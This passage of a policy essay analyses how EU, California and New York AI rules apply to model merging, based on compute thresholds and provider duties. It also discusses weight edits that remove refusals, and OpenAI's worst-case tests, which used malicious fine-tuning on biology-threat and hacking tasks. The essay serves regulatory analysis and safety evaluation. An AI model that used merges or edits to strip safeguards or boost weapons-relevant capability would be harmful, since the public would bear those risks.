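| Testing 1,000 candidate merges | 4×10¹⁸ | 35,000 |
| One parent's continued pre-training on 100 billion tokens | 4×10²¹ | 33 |

If the person merging can't find out or estimate the original model's training compute, the European Commission instead uses a fixed threshold of a third of 10²³ operations for an ordinary model and a third of 10²⁵ for one with systemic risk. Merging takes far fewer operations than either.

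The second and fourth rows matter because the guidelines contain a rule about merging. An annex explains how to add up a model's cumulative training compute, which determines whether the Act presumes systemic risk. If someone makes a model by merging or averaging weights, the compute used to train those weights counts towards the total. Merging two unrelated models that each took 6×10²⁴ operations to train would therefore give a total of 1.2×10²⁵, which is above the threshold for that presumption even though neither original model is.

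Most merges combine models with the same base, and the rule doesn't mention this case. If the base model's pre-training were counted once for each parent, merging two fine-tuned copies of a model trained with 6×10²⁴ FLOP would also exceed the threshold, although there was only one large training run. Counting it once is the more sensible reading.

It is also unclear whether the compute used to train the parent models counts towards the one-third criterion. If it does, a merge's legal status might not reflect how much the merge changes the model. Fan and colleagues gained about one point on average by mixing Qwen2.5-14B into Qwen2.5-32B. If both models had trained on the same amount of text, the smaller one's training took 44% as much compute as the larger one's, so this slight change would make Fan and colleagues providers. The Rio merge raised a software score from 6 to 23, but whether it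 made IplanRio a provider would depend on how much compute Nex-AGI had spent on fine-tuning, which IplanRio may not have known.

When developers merge their own checkpoints, as Cohere does, their duties as providers carry over to the merged version. The European Commission treats everything a provider does to a model after the start of pre-training as part of the same model's lifecycle, because techniques such as merging make it hard to say where one model ends and the next begins.

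### Room for other criteria

The text leaves room for a test that isn't based on compute. The European Commission calls the one-third figure "an indicative criterion". The underlying test is whether the modification leads to "a significant change in the model's generality, capabilities, or systemic risk", so a merge that made a model much more capable would qualify regardless of how much compute it used. The Commission adds that each case needs its own assessment and that only the EU's Court of Justice can authoritatively interpret the Act.

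In practice, there may be little room for exceptions to the one-third threshold. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says developers become providers through modification "only in exceptional circumstances", which it equates with exceeding one third. The guidelines' definition of a general-purpose model explicitly allows exceptions above and below its compute threshold, but the part on modifications has no such statement.

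Edits that remove refusals are a harder case than merges that add skills, because they can make a model more dangerous without making it more capable. The term "systemic risk" in the underlying test seems to cover these edits. But the Commission holds that a developer can't use safeguards to argue that a highly capable model poses no systemic risk. By that logic, the risk existed before the edit, and removing the safeguards wouldn't change the model's classification.

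The Commission argues that the original provider of a model with systemic risk can't reasonably foresee the effects of a modification above the threshold, so the modifier should take over the duties. This implies that the original provider is responsible for foreseeing the effects of smaller modifications, including merges. That provider has the staff and money for the work, but it can't test merges with models that don't exist yet.

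The Commission says it will review the guidelines when technology or experience requires it, and that its approach to modifications may change. The known guidelines are dated 18 July 2025, but Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* lists guidelines on general-purpose AI dated 18 July 2026. The later year is probably a mistake, but it leaves some doubt about whether a revised version exists.

The EU's AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026 and sent providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

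Another EU rule, for AI systems used for sensitive purposes such as hiring, does not depend on compute. The Act calls these systems high-risk. Schnurr (2026) explains in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* that whether a change to such a system is a "substantial modification" depends on whether it affects the system's compliance or intended purpose, and on whether the original assessment allowed for it. One of his borderline examples is an employer that lowers the cut-off in a program that ranks job applicants. This may change the system's risks even though the code and training data stay the same.

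By the same reasoning, replacing the model inside such a program with a merged model could count as a substantial modification. The rule for hiring systems does not take effect until December 2027, and in June 2026 the AI Office was still preparing guidelines on modifications.

Some researchers want a similar approach for general-purpose models. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) points out that the Act's vague definition of a model leaves it unclear whether the law regulates some modified models at all. It also describes a 2025 proposal to use changes in a modified model's behaviour, measured directly or estimated from other quantities, to decide whether it is a new model.

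### California and New York

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, applies to "frontier models" trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. According to Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), that total includes the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications". New York's RAISE Act, in force from 1 January 2027, now uses nearly the same definition.

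A merge may well be a material modification in the ordinary sense, but under these laws only compute matters. Merging models with 397 billion weights takes about 3 trillion operations, so reaching the 10²⁶ threshold would take more than 30 trillion merges. A merge therefore falls on the same side of the threshold as its base model, whose original training still counts.

Fine-tuning of the other parent models probably doesn't change this. According to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*, the modifications that count are those "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". That seems to exclude training done by other people, which the EU's annex includes.

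Someone who merges models above the threshold may still have no duties in New York. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports that a "frontier developer" is a person who has trained a frontier model. Merging isn't training in the usual sense. The heavier duties apply only to large developers, which New York now defines by revenue instead of compute, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

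New York's original text came closer to covering merges. According to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), it also covered models made from a frontier model by knowledge distillation, which trains one model to imitate another. Because this rule was based on a model's ancestry, legislators could have extended it to merges, whose ancestry can sometimes be identified from the weights, as the Rio case showed. The amended law dropped this rule.

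SB 53 defines the catastrophic risks it is meant to prevent. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists these risks, which include contributing to the death or serious injury of 50 or more people and giving expert-level help with biological weapons. But the definition matters only for models above the compute threshold. A merge of models whose base took 9×10²⁵ operations to train would fall outside the Act even if it could give such help.

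*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) names four ways to make a model more capable with less training compute: large-scale fine-tuning, reusing existing models, expanding them, and using more compute when running them. Merging fits best under reusing existing models, and layer stacking under expanding them.

*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) lists, as one policy option, requiring the original developer to prevent fine-tuning above a compute limit. A developer can do this when customers fine-tune the model on its servers, but not once they have downloaded the weights. A compute limit wouldn't stop merging even if it could be enforced.

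### OpenAI's worst-case tests

Voluntary testing isn't tied to a legal threshold. In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models with about 120 billion and 20 billion weights. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) recommends that tests of an open model cover "a reasonable range of ways a malicious party could feasibly modify the model".

Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe the method, which they call malicious fine-tuning, in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. For biology, they collected tasks related to creating biological threats and used reinforcement learning to train the model on them, with access to a web browser. For cybersecurity, they trained it to solve hacking challenges in a programming environment.

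The resulting models did worse than OpenAI's o3, which was below OpenAI's "High" capability level in both fields. Compared with other open models, gpt-oss might add slightly to what people could do in biology, but it didn't substantially advance the frontier. OpenAI found that another open model already scored as well or nearly as well on most of the biology tests. These results contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss.

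This method addresses much of the risk that a merge will combine one parent's knowledge with another's willingness to comply. The tests try to bring out everything the model can do, so a low score doesn't depend on refusals that a later merge might weaken. Training is also a stronger way to change a model than choosing merge coefficients, as Yang and colleagues found when they used the same data for both. If OpenAI's training methods couldn't bring gpt-oss to the High level, a merge of ordinary fine-tuned versions probably couldn't either.

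The guarantee has two gaps. First, the tests reflect what OpenAI's team could do in 2025, but a merge can add fine-tuning that someone does years later with better data. Second, OpenAI trained separately for biology and cybersecurity, so the results provide little evidence about a task that needs both. OpenAI could have checked the second gap with little extra work by merging its two maliciously trained versions, which share a base model, and running both sets of tests on the result.

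OpenAI's descriptions of these tests are about fine-tuning. It is unclear whether any developer or government institute has tested merges or weight edits before a release. Hu, Minixhofer and Collier's hazardous-knowledge scores came from academic research on models that were already public.

### Should capability decide who has duties?

The harm a model can do depends on its capabilities, not on how it was made. A law based on compute can impose duties on someone who spent heavily to train a mediocre model and none on someone who merged a more dangerous one. This gap matters more as open models improve, because each merge starts from more capable parents. The Commission's underlying test already refers to capabilities, so the EU could close the gap without amending the Act.

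People can't know how capable a merged model is until they test it. Testing a merge takes far more computing than making it, and a serious test of weapons knowledge also needs experts and unpublished questions. A law that applied only above some capability level would require everyone who merges models to test them, including the many people whose merges turned out to be harmless.

There is also little evidence of harm from these changes. Merging has so far raised general scores only slightly, and the large gains came from narrow combinations of skills. Hobbyists probably made many of the merges on Hugging Face. A Commission spokesperson said in The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* that businesses making small changes to existing models "should not be unduly burdened".

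The argument about hobbyists is weaker than it looks for ordinary models, because most hobbyists would have very little to do if the EU decided that merging makes someone a provider. Under the guidelines, a modifier's duties cover only the modification, and a merge has no new training data to summarise. The European Commission also exempts openly licensed models without systemic risk from the main documentation duties. The Act covers only models supplied "in the course of a commercial activity", which includes some free releases but probably not a hobbyist's experiment.

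If the base model poses systemic risk, the open-source exemptions don't apply, and a person who had spent minutes on a merge would have to notify the Commission, evaluate the model and report incidents. That is too much to ask on the present evidence. It would be more reasonable to require the developers of such base models to include merges and the removal of refusals in their pre-release tests. They already have the staff, the test questions and, if they follow OpenAI's example, several specialised versions ready to merge.
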